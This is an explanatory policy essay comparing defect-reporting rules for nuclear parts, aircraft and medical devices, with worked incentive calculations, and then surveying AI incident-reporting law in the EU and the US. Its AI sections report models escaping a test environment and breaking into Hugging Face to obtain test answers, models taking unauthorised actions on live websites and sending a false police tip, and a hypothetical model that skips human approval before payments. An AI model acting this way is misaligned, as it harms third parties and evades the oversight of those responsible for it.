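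The FDA could order Philips to write to patients but could not supply their addresses. Philips had sold many of the machines through equipment suppliers, so it depended on those firms' records and on patients registering their machines. The order also came nine months into the recall, too late for people who had kept using their machines in the meantime. In April 2024 a federal court approved a consent decree, a binding settlement with the government, that required Philips to complete the recall and restricted its sales of new breathing machines in the United States until it met a series of conditions.

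Philips and the FDA agree that the foam could degrade, but how much harm it did is still disputed. By the end of September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports that mentioned the foam or its suspected effects, including 561 reports of deaths, but such reports do not establish what caused an illness or death. Philips concluded from its own tests that the most common machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The FDA replied in October 2023 that the testing was not adequate to judge the risk. Studies in Canada and Sweden found no higher rate of cancer among users of Philips machines than among users of other brands, although some cancers take longer to develop than the period the studies covered. In April 2024 Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle American injury claims, without admitting that its machines had injured anyone.

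A doctor with Guidant's figures could have compared the danger of a short circuit with that of an operation. In June 2021 doctors could not make a similar comparison for Philips's foam, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the harm from breathing it. Philips could have begun studying that harm when the first complaints arrived, but its customers did not yet know there was anything to study.

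## Supplier, customer or regulator: who should decide

In all three American industries, the supplier judges its own finding first, and the regulator can overrule that judgment only after learning of the finding.

| | Nuclear parts | Aircraft | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the finding | The supplier, or its customers if it cannot | The maker, often through a safety review board | The maker |
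| The test | Could it create a substantial safety hazard? | Could it result in one of thirteen listed occurrences? | Did it contribute to serious harm, or would it be likely to if it happened again? |
| What starts the clock | Finishing the document that identifies the deviation | The maker's decision that the defect is reportable | Any employee becoming aware of the event |
| Who must be told | The NRC, or customers if the supplier cannot judge | The FAA | The FDA |
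| Who can overrule a decision not to report | The NRC, if an inspector questions the file | The FAA, if it hears of the defect | The FDA, if it hears of the event |

### What each party knows and stands to lose

Suppose one relay in a thousand sticks each year and each of the fifty plants has twenty relays. If the plants return their failed relays, the supplier will see about one failure a year. A typical plant will see one every fifty years. The supplier also has the drawings and batch records, so it is much more likely than a plant or the regulator to discover why the relays stick.

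But the supplier also designed the relay and has to pay for any notice, which gives it a reason to read an unclear test in its own favour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found examples of this in its review of reporting rules in nine industries. When American car safety rules were unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the faults were related to safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same faults. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key.

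A customer knows things about its own site that the supplier can only guess. A plant can measure the temperature of its relay cabinet, and UPS knew how often its mechanics looked at the MD-11's engine mountings. But a customer loses money if it has to shut a plant or ground an aircraft in response to a warning. It also has little reason to tell the other forty-nine plants what it finds, and most of the people at risk may live outside its site.

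The regulator doesn't sell relays or run pumps, and it can compare reports from many firms. But it hears about problems late. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency 10 percent. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make its work look bad.

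Independence also helps little if the regulator works from the supplier's analysis. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's account of the risk when it agreed with Boeing about the missing 737 MAX alert and when it let airlines postpone inspections of the MD-11's lugs.

The supplier should therefore investigate the cause, and each customer should decide what the fault means for its own site. The supplier has the strongest conflict of interest over the separate question of whether customers are told about the finding.

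### The supplier's threshold for sending a notice

Suppose a notice costs $0.2 million to prepare and send. If the defect is real, the notice will avert $50 million of harm. If it isn't, the money is wasted. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the notice is worth sending when

*probability that the defect is real × 50 > 0.2*

which is any probability above 0.4 percent.

The supplier would bear only a tenth of the harm, or $5 million, mostly through compensation claims. It also expects a notice to cost it $1 million in lost reputation, whether or not the defect is real. (Most of this is not a loss to everyone, because customers who leave take their business to another firm.) The supplier gains from sending the notice only when

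*probability that the defect is real × 5 > 0.2 + 1*

which is any probability above 24 percent. If its engineers put the chance at 10 percent, the notice would be worth $4.8 million to everyone together and would cost the supplier $0.7 million. Between 0.4 and 24 percent, a supplier that considers only its own accounts will stay silent when it ought to warn.

Governments can narrow this gap by making silence more expensive or a notice cheaper. With either change, the supplier's threshold is

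*(cost of the notice + lost reputation) ÷ (supplier's share of the harm + expected penalty)*

The penalties below apply only if the defect is real and the supplier has kept quiet.

| Change in the rules | Calculation ($ million) | Supplier gains from warning above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 ÷ 5 | 24% |
| A certain fine of $0.1 million | 1.2 ÷ 5.1 | 23.5% |
| A fine of $20 million, imposed in one case out of four | 1.2 ÷ 10 | 12% |
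| An officer who fears prosecution as much as a $10 million loss to the firm | 1.2 ÷ 15 | 8% |
| Protection that removes the loss of reputation | 0.2 ÷ 5 | 4% |
| Both the $20 million fine and the protection | 0.2 ÷ 10 | 2% |
| Liability for all the harm | 1.2 ÷ 50 | 2.4% |

The $0.1 million fine, which the NRC proposed for Babcock and Wilcox in 1980, barely changes the result. To bring the threshold down to 0.4 percent by fines alone, the expected penalty would have to be $295 million. Guidant paid almost exactly that amount after it was caught, but if regulators caught only one silent supplier in four, the fine would have to be about $1.2 billion to produce the same expected penalty.

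Personal liability changes the figure much only if the officer makes the decision. Nuclear staff who clear a deviation on their own may still be using a figure close to 24 percent, and an officer who fears prosecution has a reason not to ask which deviations they cleared.

Fines work better when the law also protects suppliers that report early. If reporting did not damage a supplier's reputation, an expected penalty of $45 million, rather than $295 million, would be enough to lower its threshold for warning customers to 0.4 percent. The law can protect a reputation only partly. The FDA already lets makers deny that a report is an admission, and a notice attracts less attention in an industry where every supplier sends them. The protection has to depend on prompt reporting, because a law that halved the supplier's share of the harm whether or not it had warned anyone would double its threshold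 to 48 percent.

Real suppliers seldom have a reliable probability to put into such a formula, and their conflict of interest can also distort the estimate. A review body that would act only at a probability of 24 percent can get an estimate below that threshold by assuming that the relay cabinet is cool, without anyone mentioning money. Boeing's review of the MD-11 bearing relied on three such assumptions, all of which favoured doing nothing, though there is no evidence that cost influenced them.

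The 0.4 percent threshold is also too low if customers spend money on false warnings. Suppose each of the fifty plants spends $40,000 checking its relays. The total cost of a notice is then $2.2 million, and sending it is worthwhile only if the probability of a defect is above 4.4 percent. A supplier facing enormous fines would ignore the customers' costs and warn too often. With Guidant's defibrillators, the harm from responding to a warning included deaths in surgery, though a letter advising doctors to leave the devices in place would have reduced that harm.

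### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A firm that has to report what it finds may decide not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out when a duty to disclose could do more harm than good for this reason. In their model, firms do not know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. A firm that tests must publish the result if disclosure is mandatory, but publishes good results and hides bad ones if it is voluntary. Under voluntary disclosure, customers become suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but they cannot tell which are hiding a bad result and which never tested.

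In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its maker earns 25 if customers know it is safe, 1 if they know it is dangerous, and 9 if they know that nobody has tested it. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that says nothing earns 5, because customers suspect it is hiding a danger.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 25 | 25 |
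| Profit after a bad result | 1 | 5 (the firm stays silent) |
| Average profit with testing | 13 | 15 |
| Profit without testing | 9 | 5 |
| Gain from testing | 4 | 10 |

A firm whose test costs 7 will run it only if disclosure is voluntary. Testing is worth more under that rule because the firm can withhold a bad result and because customers distrust a firm that has no result to show.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers every result that firms have. Voluntary disclosure produces more results but lets firms conceal the bad ones, so its only advantage is that customers learn that more products are safe and buy them. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

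That advantage matters much less for a defect in a product that customers already own. Good news about the relay might bring in a few orders, but the fifty plants that already bought it need to hear the bad news. The relay supplier's engineer found the defect during an unrelated repair, as often happens, and a duty to disclose cannot discourage a test that the firm runs for another reason, though it could discourage follow-up tests. Secret testing also has some value, because a firm can use the results to fix later units, as Guidant did.

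The size of the firm's liability also matters. In the same model, if a firm must compensate customers for all harm however careful it was, customers no longer need to know the risk when they buy, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If customers can take precautions, such a firm even gains from publishing bad news, provided that careless customers lose their right to compensation. The relay supplier bears only a tenth of the harm, far short of full liability.

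Other models give different answers. Shavell (1994) found in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that sellers who may keep quiet spend too much on information, and that making them disclose is better for society. That result assumes that seller and buyer start with the same information. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure is no longer best when owners know more about their assets before they investigate, as suppliers generally do.

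Penalties for withholding information can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, makes the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later. If so, fines paid to the government should not have this effect, since they do not compensate buyers.

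The most direct response to the problem is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be better if a government could perfectly control how much firms test. They doubt that regulators know enough to do so, and existing testing requirements are narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

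A narrower duty, requiring suppliers to follow up signs of trouble they receive, would be easier to enforce. The American rules for medical devices and consumer products already work this way. Under such a rule, the relay supplier could not protect itself by putting the relay back in its box instead of following up.

There is also some evidence that reporting duties make firms more careful. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because firms improved their practices. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the encryption loophole. Neither result measures how much firms searched for weaknesses, but complaints would probably not have fallen if firms had stopped looking.

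### How many warnings customers can absorb

If suppliers sent a notice whenever the probability reached 0.4 percent, 249 out of 250 notices sent at that threshold would be false alarms, and customers might then ignore the accurate one.

Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, studied how well 528 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and vets around Seattle remembered public health messages. They sent most of them occasional messages by email, fax or text, then telephoned five to ten days later to ask what the message had been about. Each additional message per week from the local health department was associated with 41 percent lower odds of remembering, which would reduce a 60 percent chance to about 47 percent. More than a quarter of those who recognised the topic when prompted also said they remembered a topic the researchers had made up.

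The study's findings are quite uncertain. The researchers did not control how many other messages people received, and fewer than a quarter of the participants subscribed to the department's mailing lists. The odds plausibly fell by anywhere from 13 to 61 percent. The messages were not emergency warnings, and remembering a message is different from acting on it.

Hospital alarms produce much heavier overload. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care sound about 820 alarms per patient a day, or roughly one every two minutes, and that more than 80 percent need no response. These figures are weak evidence about how a plant's engineering office would treat an occasional letter. Relevance and timing matter as well as volume. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*,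 clinicians described dismissing alerts that were irrelevant or badly timed, but valued ones that saved them work.

There is less evidence on recalls themselves. *A Review of Food Recalls in Canada* (Charlebois, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) defines *recall fatigue* as apathy caused by too much information about recalls. Many people keep using recalled products, but fatigue could explain only some of these cases. According to the European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021), some owners never hear of the recall, while others hear of it and do nothing. A UK government review of household appliance recalls found so little research on the subject that it had to draw on studies of warning labels.

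To add fatigue to the earlier calculation, suppose each false notice makes customers one percentage point less likely to act on a genuine one worth $50 million. That costs $0.5 million and raises the proper threshold from 0.4 to 1.4 percent, or from 4.4 to 5.4 percent if the plants also spend money on checks. Either figure is still far below the supplier's 24 percent, so fatigue is a poor reason to keep that threshold. The supplier should instead limit fatigue by sending notices only to customers with the affected batch and clearly marking which findings are confirmed and which are suspicions.

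### Ways to correct a biased review

**Starting the clock at discovery.** A deadline that runs from the moment any employee sees the problem, as in the device rules, prevents a firm from gaining time by postponing its decision. It may also lead firms to report problems they only partly understand. Wei and Heim suggest a short first report soon after discovery, which the firm can amend as it investigates. The larger weakness is enforcement. The study of late device reports summarised by BMJ Group found that, among reports with usable dates, makers were late with 22.4 percent of those on the highest-risk devices and 6.9 percent of those on the lowest-risk. Starting the clock at discovery also gives staff a reason not to record what they see, so the rules need to require a record.

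**Passing unresolved findings to customers.** The nuclear rule that suppliers must inform customers of a deviation they cannot evaluate could also cover deviations they have not finished evaluating within 60 days. Suppliers already owe the NRC an interim report at that point, and sending a copy to the affected plants would take little extra work. Plants would receive few copies, because the NRC expects few interim reports and most of them would not concern most plants. The change would not affect a supplier that evaluated the relay quickly and wrongly cleared it.

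Written reasons for not reporting a defect make the supplier's assumptions easier to challenge and a bad decision easier to prove later. If these records raised the chance of the $20 million fine from one in four to one in two, the supplier's threshold for reporting would fall from 12 to 8 percent. The device rule in the eCFR would be stronger if, like the nuclear rule, it also covered decisions not to correct anything. Even then, the reviewer would usually work for the supplier, and an inspector might never read them.

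An outside member of a review body does not lose a bonus when the firm issues a notice, and may ask questions that colleagues have stopped asking. The panel that reviewed Guidant also wanted companies to consult outside experts. But an outsider whom the supplier pays and can dismiss is only partly independent, and sees only what the staff present. An outside member of Boeing's board could have challenged the assumption that one lug would hold if the other broke, but only if someone had mentioned that the two lugs shared a bearing.

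The body's voting rule may matter as much as its membership. Suppose five members judge independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of recognising a real defect. A majority will recognise it 16 percent of the time. If any one member can refer the finding to the regulator, the chance that the defect is referred rises to 83 percent. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each member wrongly suspects a harmless deviation 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so in 23 percent of cases. That would be too many for letters to every customer but perhaps tolerable for referrals to a regulator. The real gain would be smaller, because members who share the same briefing will make the same mistakes.

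**Confidential reporting.** Since 1975, aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the FAA and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports, including information not available from any other source.

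The aviation system has proved difficult to copy. NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry from the start. The railway system lacked that support, and having a neutral host did not make up for it. Wei and Heim also found that one system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. A confidential channel therefore works best alongside a compulsory report from the firm, with separate staff handling each.

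Removing the name from a report protects a pilot, who is one of thousands, better than it protects the only engineer who tested a particular relay. Keeping his name secret would not have helped Dunn at Babcock and Wilcox either, because he stopped pressing when he thought the matter was settled. If the firm had been required to tell engineers who raised concerns what it had decided and when it had acted, Dunn would have learned that it had neither made a decision nor acted.

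## What the law now requires AI developers to report, and to whom

AI developers must report some serious incidents to regulators in the European Union and to the state government in California. Almost none of the rules in force require them to warn deployers about a safety defect, and most of the rules apply only after something has gone wrong.

An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring its models' hacking ability in a closed environment. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models, including one not yet available to the public, had caused it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes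 limited financial damage and no physical injury.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's main AI law, adopted in 2024, calls the supplier of an AI system its *provider*. It places the heaviest duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a power grid.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act comes closer than any other AI rule to a duty to warn customers about a defect. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if nobody has been harmed. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure, so a provider whose recruitment software began to rank applicants wrongly would probably have to tell the employers using it. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental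 rights, the provider must immediately investigate and inform the national authority that supervises the market. In both cases, the provider is the first to judge whether the duty applies, and Article 20 sets no deadline in days for telling deployers.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. American hospitals, by contrast, have no duty to report a ventilator malfunction that hurts no one.

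Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as the provider establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or sooner in the worst cases. The first report can be incomplete. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. The provider must inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, but it need not wait for their permission. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell other deployers of the same system about the incident.

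The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European rule for medical devices also covers malfunctions that might have led to serious harm. The AI rule leaves these out, so a near miss with a power grid would not require a report under Article 73.

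Providers do not yet have to do any of this in practice. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The postponed provisions include Articles 20 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has nothing to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

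These articles would not have covered the Hugging Face breach even without the delay, because models that a company is testing internally are not high-risk systems on the market.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duties for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties.

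Article 53(1)(b) requires an AI model's developer to provide documentation to firms that build AI systems on the model, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A dangerous fault discovered after release is arguably a limitation, so the developer would have to add it. But the Act's list of minimum contents, which includes the model's intended tasks, input formats and licence, does not mention known faults. Article 53 sets no deadline for updates and does not require the developer to send them to firms that already have the old version.

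An official *Code of Practice* explains how developers can comply. Under the Code, a developer should normally answer such a firm's request for further information within 14 days. This helps a firm that already suspects a problem and knows what to ask. A business that only uses a finished product, such as a chatbot for its staff, has no right to the documentation.

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these rules normally apply to any developer that used at least 10^25 calculations to train a model available in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in some other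 way.

Commitment 9 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into days. Its limits largely match those in Article 73:

| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73, postponed) | General-purpose models (Commitment 9, in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate limit | 5 days |
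| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's reporting periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any patterns the developer has noticed since releasing the model. A rule like this would have made it harder for Boeing to treat the MD-11's broken bearings one at a time.

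The developer decides whether an event qualifies. It must tell deployers how to report incidents to it, but Commitment 9 does not require it to tell deployers about incidents elsewhere. Information flows mainly from customers to suppliers, as it does under the FAA's hazard rule.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A break-in at another company fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. But the notification does not prove that OpenAI had to report. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and one of the models involved had not been released. A breach caused only by an unreleased model might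 fall outside the rule. GovAI adds that the EU does not require independent investigations of such incidents, or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

The Code has one provision that can apply before any harm occurs. A signatory files a safety report on each model with the AI Office, and must update it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that new evidence has seriously undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. This could cover a serious defect found in a lab, but only if it involves large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The update goes to the AI Office, not to deployers.

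### The Cyber Resilience Act

A separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices, the Cyber Resilience Act, does require notices to users. Its reporting rule, Article 14, took effect on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It reports to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three stages:

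- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours; and
- a final report, due 14 days after a remedy becomes available for an exploited weakness, or one month after the fuller notification for a severe incident.

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, or all users where appropriate, and tell them any steps they can take to protect themselves. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer does not tell users in good time, the national team may do so.

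The rule was written with attackers in mind, so it is much less useful for faults in how a model behaves. Some of these faults, such as giving dangerous medical advice, are not security problems. If a thief hides instructions in an email and an AI assistant obeys them (*prompt injection*), the developer might have to report that weakness once it has reliable evidence of the theft. If the assistant deleted a customer's records with no attacker involved, nobody would have exploited a weakness. The developer would then have to report the deletion only if it counted as a severe security incident, which is debatable.

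The Cyber Resilience Act also applies to products, such as an app or a model that customers download. It generally does not cover a service that customers reach only over the internet, unless the service is part of such a product. Many deployers use models only over the internet. OpenAI's test models were not products on the market, and the breach came two months before the Act's reporting rule took effect.

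The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes suppliers of defective software, including AI, liable for certain harm to individuals. Businesses cannot claim compensation under it. The directive gives developers a financial reason to warn users but does not require them to report.

### California, New York and Illinois

American federal law has no general rule requiring AI developers to report safety defects. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing. Broader laws cover some cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes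 certain personal information. Neither rule requires a developer to tell deployers that a model is unsafe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to deal with the most powerful models directly. It applies to *frontier developers*, which have used at least 10^26 calculations to train a model or have begun training one on that scale. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

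- Someone gains access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law sets this at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

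If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident, which limits how far it requires warnings before harm occurs.

The Hugging Face breach could qualify only under the fourth heading, because the other three require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena doubted that it met every condition. The models had escaped their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. But they might just have used every available means to finish the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The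 hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since a break-in with limited losses is much less serious than 50 deaths.

California officials then said that the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI, which shows how high the threshold is. Arnold and Llerena point out that regulators need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. But under SB 53, the developer has to answer those questions before it is required to report.

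The definitions also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, according to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack. Deployers nearly always combine a model with other software, so a developer could blame that software for an accident, much as an aircraft maker can blame an airline's maintenance, and conclude that it has nothing to report.

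SB 53 does not require developers to tell deployers about incidents. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties that can apply before any harm:

- They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.
- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that promised in its framework to warn deployers of catastrophic dangers would therefore have to keep that promise.
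- They must let staff who manage these risks report concerns anonymously inside the company, and send those who do a monthly update on what the company is doing about it. Such an update might have told Bert Dunn at Babcock and Wilcox that his warning had not gone out.

These large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

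New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and requires developers to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's law, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. New York's shorter deadline therefore would not have applied to an incident that was too minor to report in California.

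### The federal demand and the voluntary practices

In the summer of 2026, the White House drew up its own framework for overseeing powerful models and kept the text confidential. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, the version shown to companies in early August had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

The administration took a harder line in October, after the developer Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website during tests. A new White House task force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for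 notifying federal officials of incidents.

This demand is not yet a legal duty with a defined trigger and penalty. Task force head Jay Clayton said on 17 October that the group was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to send its recommendations to President Trump. Developers have good reason to comply anyway, because the same officials are deciding how to regulate them.

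"Immediately" also leaves unclear when the period starts. Hoefer describes another Anthropic test, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, perhaps two weeks later at most. The police, who had received the tip in July, complained of a delay of roughly two months. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no incentive to check its logs sooner.

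On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the technical standards agency NIST and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A *control near-miss* is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

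Neither definition requires harm, so the Hugging Face breach would have counted. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised and give them timelines and transcripts. They should make any reports the law requires, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about other incidents and near misses. The agencies also want developers to share lessons with others in the supply chain, such as firms that provide testing or computing services.

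The list of parties to notify does not include deployers whose systems are unharmed, even if they use the same model. The agencies also treat an action caused by a prompt injection as one the model was instructed to take, so vulnerability to such attacks would not by itself count as a control incident.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 would require reports before anyone is harmed. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the first, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred. The Secretary would decide which developers and models the law covered.

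The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists several kinds of reportable event, including a model trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorised access to computer systems. It would also cover some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. Behaviour that appears solely in a test designed to provoke it would be exempt, provided that the model is not in commercial use and the behaviour doesn't suggest how the model would behave in such use. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, since OpenAI had not designed its test to make the models attack another company.

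Moran's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for a violation. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, except to enforce the reporting law, but a claimant could still sue based on facts discovered independently. The bill does not require anyone to tell deployers, and it exempts reports from public-records laws, so deployers could not use those laws to get them. The Secretary could use the information to prevent a risk to public safety, which might include warning deployers, but would not have to.

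Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It borrows California's four kinds of incident but does not require death or injury for two of them. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would be a critical safety incident by itself, and so would "loss of control" of a model (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill does not define loss of control, but an escape from a closed test environment would be an obvious example. Developers would have 72 hours to report. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

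Neither bill has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original would have replaced the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Trahan's party will control the House.

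A third bill, Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026), would set up a voluntary system for sharing information with NIST. It defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment. This definition is broader than the one in any of the state laws, but developers would not have to report anything under the bill.

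### A defect found before any harm

The Hugging Face breach was an incident with a victim. Suppose instead that a developer finds a defect before any deployer has reported a loss. The developer sells fifty businesses access to a model over the internet, and one of them has built recruitment software on the model, which it sells to employers. In December 2026, one of the developer's engineers finds that during very long tasks the model stops following instructions to get a person's approval before making a payment or deleting a file.

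| Rule | Must the developer report the fault to a government? | Must it tell the fifty deployers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation duty, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Only by updating its documentation for firms that build on the model, with no deadline |
| EU Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Only if the fault undermines its case for accepting large-scale risks | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not unless attackers exploit the fault or it causes a severe security incident, and perhaps not even then for an online service | On the same conditions |
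| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | No, unless the model is deceiving the developer and the risk of catastrophe has risen | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No, but it may volunteer a report of a near miss | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Perhaps, within 7 days | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Perhaps, within 72 hours | Its incident reports would go to the Commerce Department |

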